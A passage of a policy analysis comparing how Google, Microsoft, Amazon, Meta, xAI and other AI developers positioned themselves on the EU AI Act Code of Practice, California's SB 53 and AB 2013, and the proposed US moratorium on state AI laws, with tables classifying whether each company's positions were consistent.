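In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* reports that Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied on behalf of its members, which include all four companies. According to AppleInsider, none of the four would comment.

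Another association, TechNet, had asked the White House in March for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Google, Amazon and Anthropic all belong to TechNet, but Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium in Congress, so membership doesn't reliably show what a company wanted.

An unnamed tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it directly would look greedy. The lobbyist apparently opposed the moratorium, and without a name it is hard to know how much he or she had seen. If the account is accurate, it is a good example of companies using associations to protect their reputations.

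Google's submission does not establish whether it supported the moratorium. Its support is plausible because it had asked for preemption in its own name, but it had also asked for an accompanying national framework, which the moratorium did not include.

Microsoft's case is more puzzling. That same month its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said that bans on regulation would "hold us back", The Guardian reported. Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist* quotes him more fully, including his remark that regulation was among the things that make the field "go faster in many ways". If Microsoft had told senators that state regulation would slow American AI down, it would seem to have reversed its argument. However, Horvitz was talking about what scientists should tell governments and did not claim to speak for the company. Microsoft also never confirmed the lobbying, so neither statement is clearly its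 own.

The evidence on SB 53 is no better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Amazon belong, as opposing the bill unless the legislature amended it. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in August that SB 53 would create an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime". The committee's summary does not name Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

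In 2024, Google opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in its own name, writing that it would make the state "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters (2024). Microsoft did not formally oppose the bill but said it would prefer a national law. Google may have kept quiet about SB 53 because it minded the milder bill less, or because it was content to let its associations object. The deadline for reporting incidents probably did not keep Google from supporting SB 53, since Google suggested a much shorter one to the EU in October 2025.

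### Comparing the three companies

All three companies signed the EU's Code, but they differed in what they said about regulation. Google was the most openly hostile to the Code, but it made much the same complaints in the EU and the US. It was clearer than OpenAI about what it thought of European rules. Microsoft seemed the most comfortable with regulation, but it spoke mostly in general terms. Amazon made few statements, and they are compatible with nearly any policy except heavy regulation.

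The differences between Google's EU and US positions count as explained because the AI Act's duties applied whether or not Google signed the EU code of practice, while US rules were still under debate. EU and US copyright law also differ. Microsoft and Amazon belong to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that defended existing US copyright law in a comment to the White House, but membership does not establish either company's own position.

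| Subject | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that use a model | Accepted in the Code and supported in the US: consistent | Accepted in the Code; no specific US position: insufficient evidence | Accepted in the Code; no specific US position: insufficient evidence |
| Broad disclosure duties | Accepted in the EU with a complaint; opposed to the White House: explained difference | No specific US position: insufficient evidence | No specific US position: insufficient evidence |
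| Government testing of models | Binding in the EU; voluntary home-government tests proposed in the US: explained difference | General support for assessment before release in 2026: insufficient evidence | No specific US position: insufficient evidence |
| Copyright opt-outs | Accepted in the Code with a complaint; fair use defended in the US: explained difference | Only a coalition's comment in the US: insufficient evidence | Only a coalition's comment in the US: insufficient evidence |
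| State moratorium | Asked for preemption with a national framework; no comment on the moratorium: insufficient evidence | Chief scientist criticised bans on regulation; no comment from the company: insufficient evidence | Complained of a patchwork; no comment on the moratorium: insufficient evidence |
| Safety frameworks and incident reporting in SB 53 | Accepted similar duties in the Code; only its associations took a position on SB 53: insufficient evidence | Accepted similar duties in the Code; only its association took a position on SB 53: insufficient evidence | Accepted similar duties in the Code; only its associations took a position on SB 53: insufficient evidence |

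## Meta and xAI: refusing all or part of the Code

Meta appears to have been the most consistent of the seven developers. It was the only one to reject the whole Code, and it also campaigned against AI regulation in the US. xAI accepted the Code's most demanding chapter but rejected the other two, and later sued California over a law on training data.

### Kaplan's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. Kroet (2025) quotes his two reasons, that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*, he also said that Meta shared the concerns about overreach raised by the European companies that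 had asked for a two-year delay. His post gave no example of an uncertainty or of an excessive measure, so the objections have to be tested against the Code itself.

The Code is unclear on some points, such as which opt-out signals developers must respect besides robots.txt and when publishing a safety summary is "necessary". Most of this vagueness comes from the AI Act. A company that refuses the Code must still work out what the Act means by a copyright policy or by reducing systemic risk, but without the Code's guidance.

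The objection about scope is stronger. EPRS counts 40 measures in the Code, five of them on copyright, whereas the Act covers the same subjects in a few paragraphs. The Act's articles do not expressly require free model access for outside researchers or a complaints process for rights holders, but the Code includes both. Still, any guide to a vague law will contain details that the law lacks, and providers may comply with the Act in other ways. The extra measures would become a serious legal problem if the AI Office penalised a non-signatory for ignoring one that the Act does not require.

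Meta's two objections, that the Code was uncertain and that it went beyond the Act, would also have been hard to satisfy together. Adding detail to make the Code more certain would have taken it further beyond the Act's wording, and keeping to that wording would have left it as vague as the Act. This is consistent with Meta's request in October that the EU remove the rules on general-purpose models altogether.

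ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that the EU responded with a reminder of the consequences of refusing. This did not answer Kaplan's argument. On 1 August the Commission and the member states confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply, meaning that it covers the Act's duties well enough. They did not address whether it asks for too much.

### What refusal did not avoid

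The Act's duties applied to Meta anyway, including those on systemic risk. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes such risk. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Llama's status as open source is also doubtful. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, says the restrictions in Meta's licence disqualify Llama. Many people call such models "open-weight" instead, because anyone can download the weights.

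Signing may have been more burdensome for Meta than proving compliance another way, as in the invented example. A developer that releases its weights cannot take them back or see much of what people do with them, so it could have more trouble keeping the Code's commitments on monitoring and withdrawing models. But The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta's newest flagship model, Muse Spark, is closed, and Meta still had not signed by September 2026. If open weights had been the main obstacle, Meta would have had good reason to reconsider.

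### What Meta asked for in Washington

Meta devoted most of its White House submission to open models. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on, "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". Meta did not mention, as Platformer points out, that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. According to PYMNTS, Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models where possible, and warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation.

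Platformer found that Meta never used the word "safety" in the submission. This is weak evidence of Meta's views, because the administration had made clear that it disliked the subject. Anthropic used the word only when naming the AI Safety Institute.

Meta also cited DeepSeek in its October paper to the EU, this time as evidence against the Act's compute threshold. The two claims are compatible, since a Chinese company can be a dangerous rival and also build capable models that fall below a compute threshold. Meta used both to argue that governments should restrict companies like itself less.

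Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Such an order could state the government's opinion but would not bind the courts, which decide fair use under a statute. Meta later asked the EU to narrow its copyright duties too. Meta had not promised to honour opt-outs in Europe, so unlike OpenAI and Google, it did not have to explain how it could make that promise while defending fair use in the US.

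On 24 July, six days after he rejected the Code, Kaplan called the White House's AI Action Plan "incredibly important" and said it was about "putting our country first", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Both positions are consistent with a company wanting less regulation.

### The moratorium and Meta's political committees

Meta would not comment on the state moratorium, but there is more circumstantial evidence about its position than about the positions of the other companies that declined to comment. According to Obsolete, a lobbying group called American Edge, which had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements supporting the moratorium.

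On its website, Meta lists American Edge and INCOMPAS, the association that lobbied for the moratorium, among the outside groups it worked with in 2025. It says that it does not always agree with these groups and that working with them is not an endorsement. This disclaimer is reasonable for a list that includes dozens of local chambers of commerce, but less convincing for a group that Meta had funded so heavily. Even so, the funding does not show that Meta approved the advertisements, and Meta had not asked for the moratorium in its own name.

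Meta's political committees are better evidence because Meta set them up itself. In August 2025 it announced a super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. A spokesperson said that California's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger the state's lead in technology (Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*). On 23 September Meta launched a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state elections across the country. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports that Meta wanted to fend off what it considered poorly drafted state bills on technology, of which it counted 1,100 that year.

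Meta's committees spent company money, whereas OpenAI's president backed Leading the Future personally. Meta says the committees are meant to elect candidates who share its policy priorities, so they show that Meta opposed much of what state legislatures were doing.

Meta's spending on the committees does not show what it thought of any particular duty. One of the second committee's stated aims was to put parents in charge of how children use apps and AI, and states were also considering limits on data centres. Meta had already published a safety framework, so it probably did not spend this much merely to avoid a law requiring one.

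Meta gave $45 million to the national committee and $20 million to the Californian one. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the two committees returned $25 million in July and August 2026. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The remaining $40 million was still a large sum for state politics. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) calculates that Meta, Google and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races that year.

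### Did Meta support SB 53?

Meta opposed SB 1047, the stricter 2024 bill, telling legislators that it would "deter AI innovation in California" (Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024)). In 2025 it lobbied on SB 53, according to Dataconomy's *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (2025), and Government Technology names it among the bill's most vocal opponents.

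But when Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a Meta spokesperson said the company supported balanced regulation and called the law "a positive step in that direction". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* treats this as a sign that developers other than Anthropic supported the bill. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, is more cautious, citing a Politico report that neither Meta nor OpenAI openly championed the bill.

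Lima-Strong's account fits the dates better. Meta praised SB 53 once it could no longer stop the bill, and had launched its second committee against state regulation six days earlier. Several associations that Meta belongs to, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed the bill, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked Newsom to veto it. Meta did not publicly disagree with them, though its silence is weak evidence of its own view.

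On a more charitable reading, a company could sincerely find the Code excessive and SB 53 acceptable, because SB 53 is much less demanding and its compute threshold is high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B. The difference between the company's positions would then count as explained.

This reading is hard to reconcile with Meta's October paper, in which Meta objected to more than the burden. It also opposed regulating models rather than their uses, and using training compute to decide which models to regulate. SB 53 does both, yet Meta called it a positive step in California within about a month of rejecting the whole approach in Brussels.

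If "a positive step" meant that SB 53 was good policy, Meta contradicted itself, and this is an argument reversal. If Meta was being polite to a governor who had just signed the bill, it made no real claim about how to regulate AI. The phrase is too vague to tell which, so the pair counts as insufficient evidence, though it comes close to a reversal.

Meta was therefore the most consistent opponent of binding rules on AI models, but Google and Anthropic had more consistent records overall. Google complained about disclosure in both the EU and the US and never praised SB 53, and Anthropic supported safety frameworks in both.

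### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025. It wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an overreach (The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). The European Commission says that xAI must therefore prove compliance another way on those two subjects.

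xAI probably objected to what the transparency and copyright chapters cover, such as records of training data and limits on web crawling. If paperwork had been its only objection, it would probably have rejected the safety chapter first, because that chapter requires more paperwork than the other two.

By signing the safety chapter, xAI agreed to send the AI Office a report that includes a high-level description of how it developed its model, including the data. It therefore cannot have objected to all disclosure to regulators about its data. But the Transparency chapter's form asks for more detail, and some of that information goes to the companies that build on the model.

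### Musk's support for SB 1047

Elon Musk, who founded and controls xAI, backed California's SB 1047 on X on 26 August 2024. He said that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass the bill, and that he had argued for AI regulation for more than twenty years. The legislature passed the bill within days.

If xAI itself had supported SB 1047, that would have been strong evidence that it backed regulation voluntarily. The bill went further than SB 53, since it would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. It would probably have applied to xAI, which was spending heavily on training.

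However, Musk's post gave his own opinion and did not commit xAI to anything. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, so he may not have minded annoying a competitor. A year later, xAI could have supported SB 53 in its own name, but the California Assembly committee did not list it among the bill's supporters.

Musk's personal views and xAI's legal arguments do not always match. In April 2025 he replied "I agree" to a post by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that called for deleting all intellectual property law. Eight months later xAI went to court to protect its trade secrets, which are a form of intellectual property. This would look like a reversal if xAI itself had endorsed Dorsey's idea.

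### The lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI filed its federal lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the training data law AB 2013 took effect. Goodwin (2026) explains that xAI wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently block it. The summary that the law requires covers twelve categories of information.

xAI makes three constitutional claims, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists. Under the First Amendment, it argues that the state is forcing it to speak. Under the Fifth, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation, it argues that publication would destroy the value of its trade secrets. Under the Fourteenth, it argues that the law is too vague for a company to know what to disclose. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description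 of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

xAI's claims about vagueness and trade secrets are awkward to combine. To show that the law takes its property, xAI has to show that it requires disclosing specific secrets. But if the law is so vague that a very general summary might satisfy it, xAI might be able to comply without disclosing anything valuable. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" and notes that, as of January, California had not yet enforced it.

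Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He ruled only on whether to block the law while the case continues, so AI Law Wiki overstates the decision when it describes it as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

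xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In July 2026 Bonta told the court that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, since it makes developers give customers facts that help them choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). US courts are more willing to let governments compel factual statements about a product than other kinds of speech. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Their efforts count somewhat against the claim that compliance destroys trade secrets, although xAI's secrets may be different.

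The closest European equivalent is the public summary of training data required by the AI Act. The First Amendment does not apply in Europe, but xAI's claim about trade secrets would. If a summary of its data would ruin xAI in California, a similarly detailed EU summary would do the same damage, since competitors can read both. xAI's July statement did not specifically mention the EU summary, but it did reject a chapter of the Code that mostly requires confidential records about training data. The two positions are consistent, because a company that objects to keeping such records for a regulator would presumably object even more to publishing the information.

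### Does xAI accept safety rules?

xAI appears to accept safety rules but reject rules on copyright and data disclosure. There is good evidence that it rejects data disclosure rules wherever they arise. The evidence on copyright comes only from the EU, because the US has no comparable rule.

xAI's objections also extend beyond these subjects. Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* reports that the company sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. That law regulates uses of AI and has little to do with copyright or training data. In Europe, too, xAI criticised parts of the AI Act itself as well as two chapters of the Code.

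The California lawsuit could also weaken safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad First Amendment ruling would affect transparency laws well beyond training data. A court might also regard SB 53's publication requirements as compelled speech. xAI has not asked the court to strike down SB 53, and a narrow win on trade secret grounds would not affect it. The Code's safety chapter relies mainly on confidential reports, so xAI could accept it and still oppose mandatory publication in the US.

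xAI's own safety record before it signed was poor. The draft framework it released in February 2025 covered only future models, and xAI said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Both companies compete with xAI, but the missing document was easy for anyone to confirm.

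On 20 August, about three weeks after agreeing to sign the safety chapter, xAI published a full framework and a model card for Grok 4. The agreement may have prompted this, although the missed deadline and the criticism would have been sufficient reasons. xAI's earlier lapses broke the promises it had made at the Seoul summit and in its draft framework, but did not breach the Code, which it had not yet signed, or the Act, whose duties did not yet apply to Grok 4.

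Around the end of 2025, people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such images are not among the Code's four named risks, though signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The episode is hard to reconcile with xAI's stated support for AI safety, though it does not prove that xAI broke its commitments under the Code.

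### Consistency and responsibility

*The Week in AI Governance*, a commentary on the signatures, argues that their most important result was to bring every leading developer except Meta under the safety chapter. It calls Meta a "rogue state defector" that cares nothing about safety. Meta could fit that description and still be fairly consistent, because the test of consistency compares a company's positions only with each other, and a developer that opposed every safety rule in every country with the same bad argument would pass.

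The test also does not show that Meta was wrong. If regulating uses prevents more harm than regulating models, Meta was right to oppose the Code, and the other developers accepted a worse policy. Deciding this requires evidence about which rules prevent harm, and comparing Meta's statements does not provide it. The refusal is also too little evidence for the critic's remark about Meta's motives, since Meta had published a safety framework five months before it turned down the Code.

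A less consistent company can sometimes behave better. A developer that accepts incident reporting in the EU but opposes it in California is less consistent than one that opposes it everywhere, but at least one regulator will hear about its accidents. In 2025 xAI promised to report to the AI Office on its most serious risks, and Meta made no such promise. If xAI keeps its promise, that counts in its favour, however inconsistent its other positions are.

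### Classifying the positions of Meta and xAI

| Company | Subject | Positions compared | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Safety frameworks and incident reporting | Refused the Code and asked the EU to drop rules on models; lobbied on SB 53, then called it a positive step | Insufficient evidence, close to argument reversal |
| Meta | Copyright limits on training | Refused the Code and asked the EU to narrow its duties; asked the White House to declare training fair use | Consistent |
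| Meta | Many regulators or one | Preferred the AI Office to national regulators for large platforms; warned the White House about fragmented state rules | Consistent |
| Meta | Pausing AI rules | Asked the EU for a pause; no comment on the state moratorium, though a group it had funded advertised for it | Insufficient evidence |
| xAI | Disclosure of training data | Rejected the Transparency chapter; sued to block AB 2013 | Consistent |
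| xAI | Safety frameworks and incident reporting | Accepted in the Code; no known position on SB 53, and Musk's support for SB 1047 was personal | Insufficient evidence |
| xAI | Copyright opt-outs | Rejected the Copyright chapter; no comparable US position | Insufficient evidence |
| xAI | Rules on uses of AI | Criticised unnamed parts of the AI Act; sued to block Colorado's law | Insufficient evidence |

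## What explains the differences between the companies

Seven developers faced the same AI Act in July 2025 but made three different choices about the Code. News From The States described American companies as split between supporting the Code and criticizing it. Differences between EU and US law can't explain why Google signed and Meta refused, though they may explain why a single company acts differently in the EU and the US.

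Five other explanations are worth testing. They overlap, and a company can have several motives at once, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What a company would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest compliance cost | Sign the Code if signing is the cheapest way to comply, and resist US rules that are not yet law | Backing a binding rule that raises its own costs |
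| One standard over many | Accept even a strict rule if it replaces many others | Asking for an arrangement in which companies follow different rules |
| Tailoring to the audience | Make different requests or claims to different audiences at about the same time | Making the same request to everyone |
| US government favour | Avoid what the White House dislikes, and change position when the government changes | Signing the Code, or holding the same position under Biden and Trump |
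| A settled view of risk | Take the same side on the same kind of risk everywhere, for years | Changing sides without new evidence |

### Compliance costs

Cost explains more of the companies' positions in 2025 than anything else, though partly because it is easy to fit to the facts. Google signed the Code while complaining about it, and OpenAI signed it and then sought an exemption in California, much as the cost-minimising developer in the invented example would. Amazon and Microsoft also fit, but they said so little about particular American rules that almost any explanation would fit them.

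Lehane was fairly open about OpenAI's reasoning, telling reporters in March that companies that let the federal government review their models should get something in return: "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He added that state rules would not be nearly as good as federal ones, so his argument was about quality as well as cost. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI and most of its leading rivals had already agreed to such testing voluntarily under Biden. OpenAI was therefore asking for relief from state law in return for something it had largely promised already. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes such requests as "pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation".

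Meta and xAI fit the cost explanation only if signing the chapters they rejected would have cost them more than proving compliance another way. One could assume this about any company after seeing what it chose, so the assumption needs independent evidence. xAI went to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data, which suggests that it regards such disclosure as expensive. The evidence for Meta is weaker, because the extra burden of open weights can't explain why it still has not signed after releasing a closed flagship model.

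SB 53 is a better test of whether costs explain the companies' positions, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced similar costs under it, yet OpenAI asked for an exemption and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic may have hoped that the law would burden careless rivals, but OpenAI had much the same practices and so had the same reason to support it.

### One standard or many

Companies that don't build frontier models also complained about a patchwork of state laws. Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which mainly use AI, asked the White House for federal preemption, according to PYMNTS. Just Security's comparison of the submissions quotes the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, as wanting a federal law with "strong preemption" that would also protect consumers. The complaint was therefore probably sincere, but a company that cared only about cost would make it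 too, because fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one.

The two explanations predict different positions when the single standard is strict. Anthropic asked for a binding national standard, though a fairly light one, and backed a state law while no national standard existed. Google wanted a national framework but did not say whether it would bind developers. Meta wanted one EU regulator instead of dozens, but also wanted the EU to abolish the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI's 2025 proposals fit the single-standard explanation worst, because they would have let companies choose between very different arrangements or, in the March version, join none.

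The patchwork of state laws has turned out smaller than the companies feared, at least for frontier safety. In March 2025 Lehane counted 781 state bills that year related to AI, on a wide range of subjects. By July 2026, METR (2026) listed three state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same list of risks. The laws differ mainly in detail. New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer followed the required procedures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar pattern in a wider set of frameworks, which largely agree on how to govern frontier AI but differ on what to govern.

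Nobody could have known this in March 2025, so it doesn't make the earlier complaints unreasonable. It may be one reason OpenAI has since become more open to state laws. But complying with a second law also costs little if it resembles the first, so the change doesn't show whether OpenAI cared about uniformity or cost.

### The audience

In March, OpenAI criticised EU-style state laws to a Republican White House, and in August it recommended the EU Code to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Tailoring to each audience could explain the difference, but so could events between the two texts. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, which made relief from Congress less likely. The Commission published the final Code and OpenAI signed it, which gave the company an argument it could not have used in March. SB 53 also grew from a narrow bill into one that covered OpenAI's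 safety practices. By August, a company that wanted relief from state law would have had good reason to turn to Newsom.

OpenAI's letter to Newsom and its web post about the letter allow a cleaner comparison between audiences, because they were only a day apart. Both made the same request, but the post gave Europe less prominence. Anthropic's statements allow a comparison over time with the same audience, because its language on disclosure hardened between March and July while it was addressing the same administration.

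There is decent evidence that companies chose their arguments to suit the audience, but little evidence that they changed what they asked for. All of these texts were public, and companies may tailor their requests much more in private.

### Counting the word "safety"

The use of the word "safety" in the companies' March submissions to the White House seems to be a simple measure of tailoring. Platformer reported that the word appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in references to the AI Safety Institute. Vice President Vance had said in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Platformer concluded that the companies had listened.

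A recount of three of the originals gives slightly different numbers.

| Submission | Platformer's count | Recount | Where the word appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | Once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and twice in a sentence about standards bodies and foreign regulators |
| Google | 1 | 1 | In a request for the government to develop "safety benchmarks" |
| Anthropic | Institute's name only | 2 | Both times in the names of government institutes; also once in a report title in a footnote |

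The corrections don't affect Platformer's main point, since three uses of "safety" in fifteen pages is still very few for a company that talks about it so much. But the count is a poor guide to the companies' policy positions. OpenAI used the word more often than Anthropic, yet it wanted cooperation with the government to be voluntary, whereas Anthropic said the government should require testing if there was evidence of critical risks. Two of OpenAI's three uses come in a request that Washington encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies", which sounds more like a call for lighter rules than for safer models.

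Anthropic's count also depends on the name of the government's institute, which the administration changed to CAISI three months after Anthropic sent its requests. If Anthropic had sent the same requests in the autumn, using the new name, the word "safety" would not have appeared in its main text, even with no change in policy.

Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI's risks as a matter of national security. The comparison is apt, since a company's wording shows how it hoped to persuade the US administration, but readers have to look at the request itself to see what it wanted done.

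### Favour and fear in Washington

The companies tried to please the new administration. OpenAI's submission opens with a quotation from President Trump's executive order, and Google agreed with Vance that America must "catch lightning in a bottle". These gestures required no concessions, so they are weak evidence that the companies would have given anything up to stay in favour.

Signing the Code is better evidence of how much fear of Washington influenced the developers, because the US Mission had urged the Commission not to adopt it. Five of the seven developers signed all of it, and xAI signed one chapter, so this fear evidently did not outweigh the advantages of signing. But the administration blamed the Commission for pressuring the companies, so signing may not have hurt their standing in Washington as much as it would have if the administration had threatened to punish signatories.

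Meta's objections to EU rules are older than the second Trump administration, although its refusal seems to fit the wish for favour because Kaplan praised the White House's plan six days later. According to *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, Meta lobbied the EU in 2022 and 2023 against strict obligations for general-purpose models and for exemptions for open-source ones. Google also lobbied in those years to keep general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk category. Biden was president then, so both companies had reasons other than Trump's approval to want lighter rules in Europe.

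Anthropic's positions contradict the explanation most clearly. The company lobbied against the moratorium, and its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, though mostly favourable, described export controls and transparency standards as "crucial next steps".

The best evidence for the favour explanation is that OpenAI and Microsoft changed what they asked for. Meyer noted that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago" and now wanted a voluntary arrangement. Microsoft had praised a licensing framework in 2023 but concentrated on energy, data and skills in 2025. Both shifts coincided with the arrival of a president who disliked regulation. They also coincided with a surge of bills, and calling for legislation is less risky when none is close to passing. In 2026 OpenAI started asking for mandatory rules again while Trump was still president, so the change of government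 can't fully explain the shifts.

### Views about which risks deserve regulation

Google has long held much the same view of who should bear responsibility, in both Brussels and Washington and under two presidents. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the AI Act negotiations, Google wanted regulation to apply further down the value chain, to the companies that put models to use. In its March 2025 submission, Google wrote that the actor with the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. Meta similarly argues that governments should regulate uses instead of models.

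These beliefs may well be sincere, but they are also convenient for companies that build models. Google's principle is not purely self-serving, because it would leave Google with duties wherever it puts its own models into products such as search, but it would still move much of the responsibility to other companies. The records of Google and Meta therefore fit both a settled view of risk and a settled wish for a lighter regulatory burden, and nothing they did in 2025 distinguishes between these explanations.

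Anthropic's record is more useful for choosing between these explanations. Its request for compulsory testing cites an essay it published in October 2024, before Trump's election, and it later backed SB 53 despite some political harm to itself. A belief that severe risks need binding rules explains this better than cost or political favour does. But that belief doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted so much less from American law than it had accepted in the Code, unless one accepts its account of transparency as an interim step.

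xAI's choice of chapters looks like a view of risk put into practice, with catastrophic risks on one side and copyright on the other. The evidence is thin, because xAI took no known position on SB 53 and published its full safety framework late. OpenAI fits this explanation worst. It went from calling for legislation to proposing voluntary cooperation, then asked for an exemption, and then asked for mandatory rules. It attributed only the last of these changes to new evidence about AI.

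### The Brussels effect

The EU's rules might also spread beyond Europe, a process known as the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto form, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules outside Europe, from a de jure form, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

The de facto form depends on whether a company can cheaply confine its compliance to Europe. Suppose, with invented figures, that building a safeguard into one worldwide model costs 6. Building it into a separate European model would cost only 3, but maintaining two models would cost another 5. The developer saves 2 by selling the safer model everywhere, even though no other law requires the safeguard. A report to the AI Office is easier to confine to Europe, because the developer can send it to Brussels without giving anything to California.

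As long as a developer sells the same model everywhere, the Code's requirements for outside testing before release, protection of model weights and limits on web crawling should also affect what it does outside the EU. The requirements for risk reports and incident reports need not have any effect there. Legal protection for whistleblowers extends least beyond the EU because, as METR notes, the EU's directive covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

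So far there is little direct evidence of either pattern. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies and found that only 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent, or about 205 companies, cited the AI Act. Some 47 percent of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, which is about 96 companies, or roughly 3 percent of the sample. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, presented the 47 percent figure as a sign that Brussels was beginning to set a global standard, but the foundation itself called the effect "not yet broad-based".

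Citing the Act also does not show that a company follows it where it does not apply. Hajdari writes that the foreign companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But the Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so many of them were probably describing a law that binds them. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues from the same data that separate systems for each market may be too complex and risky. It also concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services.

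Evidence on what companies actually do is scarcer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, compares signatories of the Code with non-signatories. But it describes the Code's effect on transparency as "minimal" so far, because it came out midway through the scoring and the EU could not yet impose fines. Any gap between the two groups would mostly reflect practices that predate the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise considers it too early to assess in detail how the EU and Californian rules affect risk management.

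The de jure form has somewhat more support. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's bulletin, finds a "striking resemblance" between California's new transparency rules and the AI Act's, close enough for companies to run one global compliance programme. But SB 53 also had American sources and is stricter than the Code in places, so California was not simply copying the EU.

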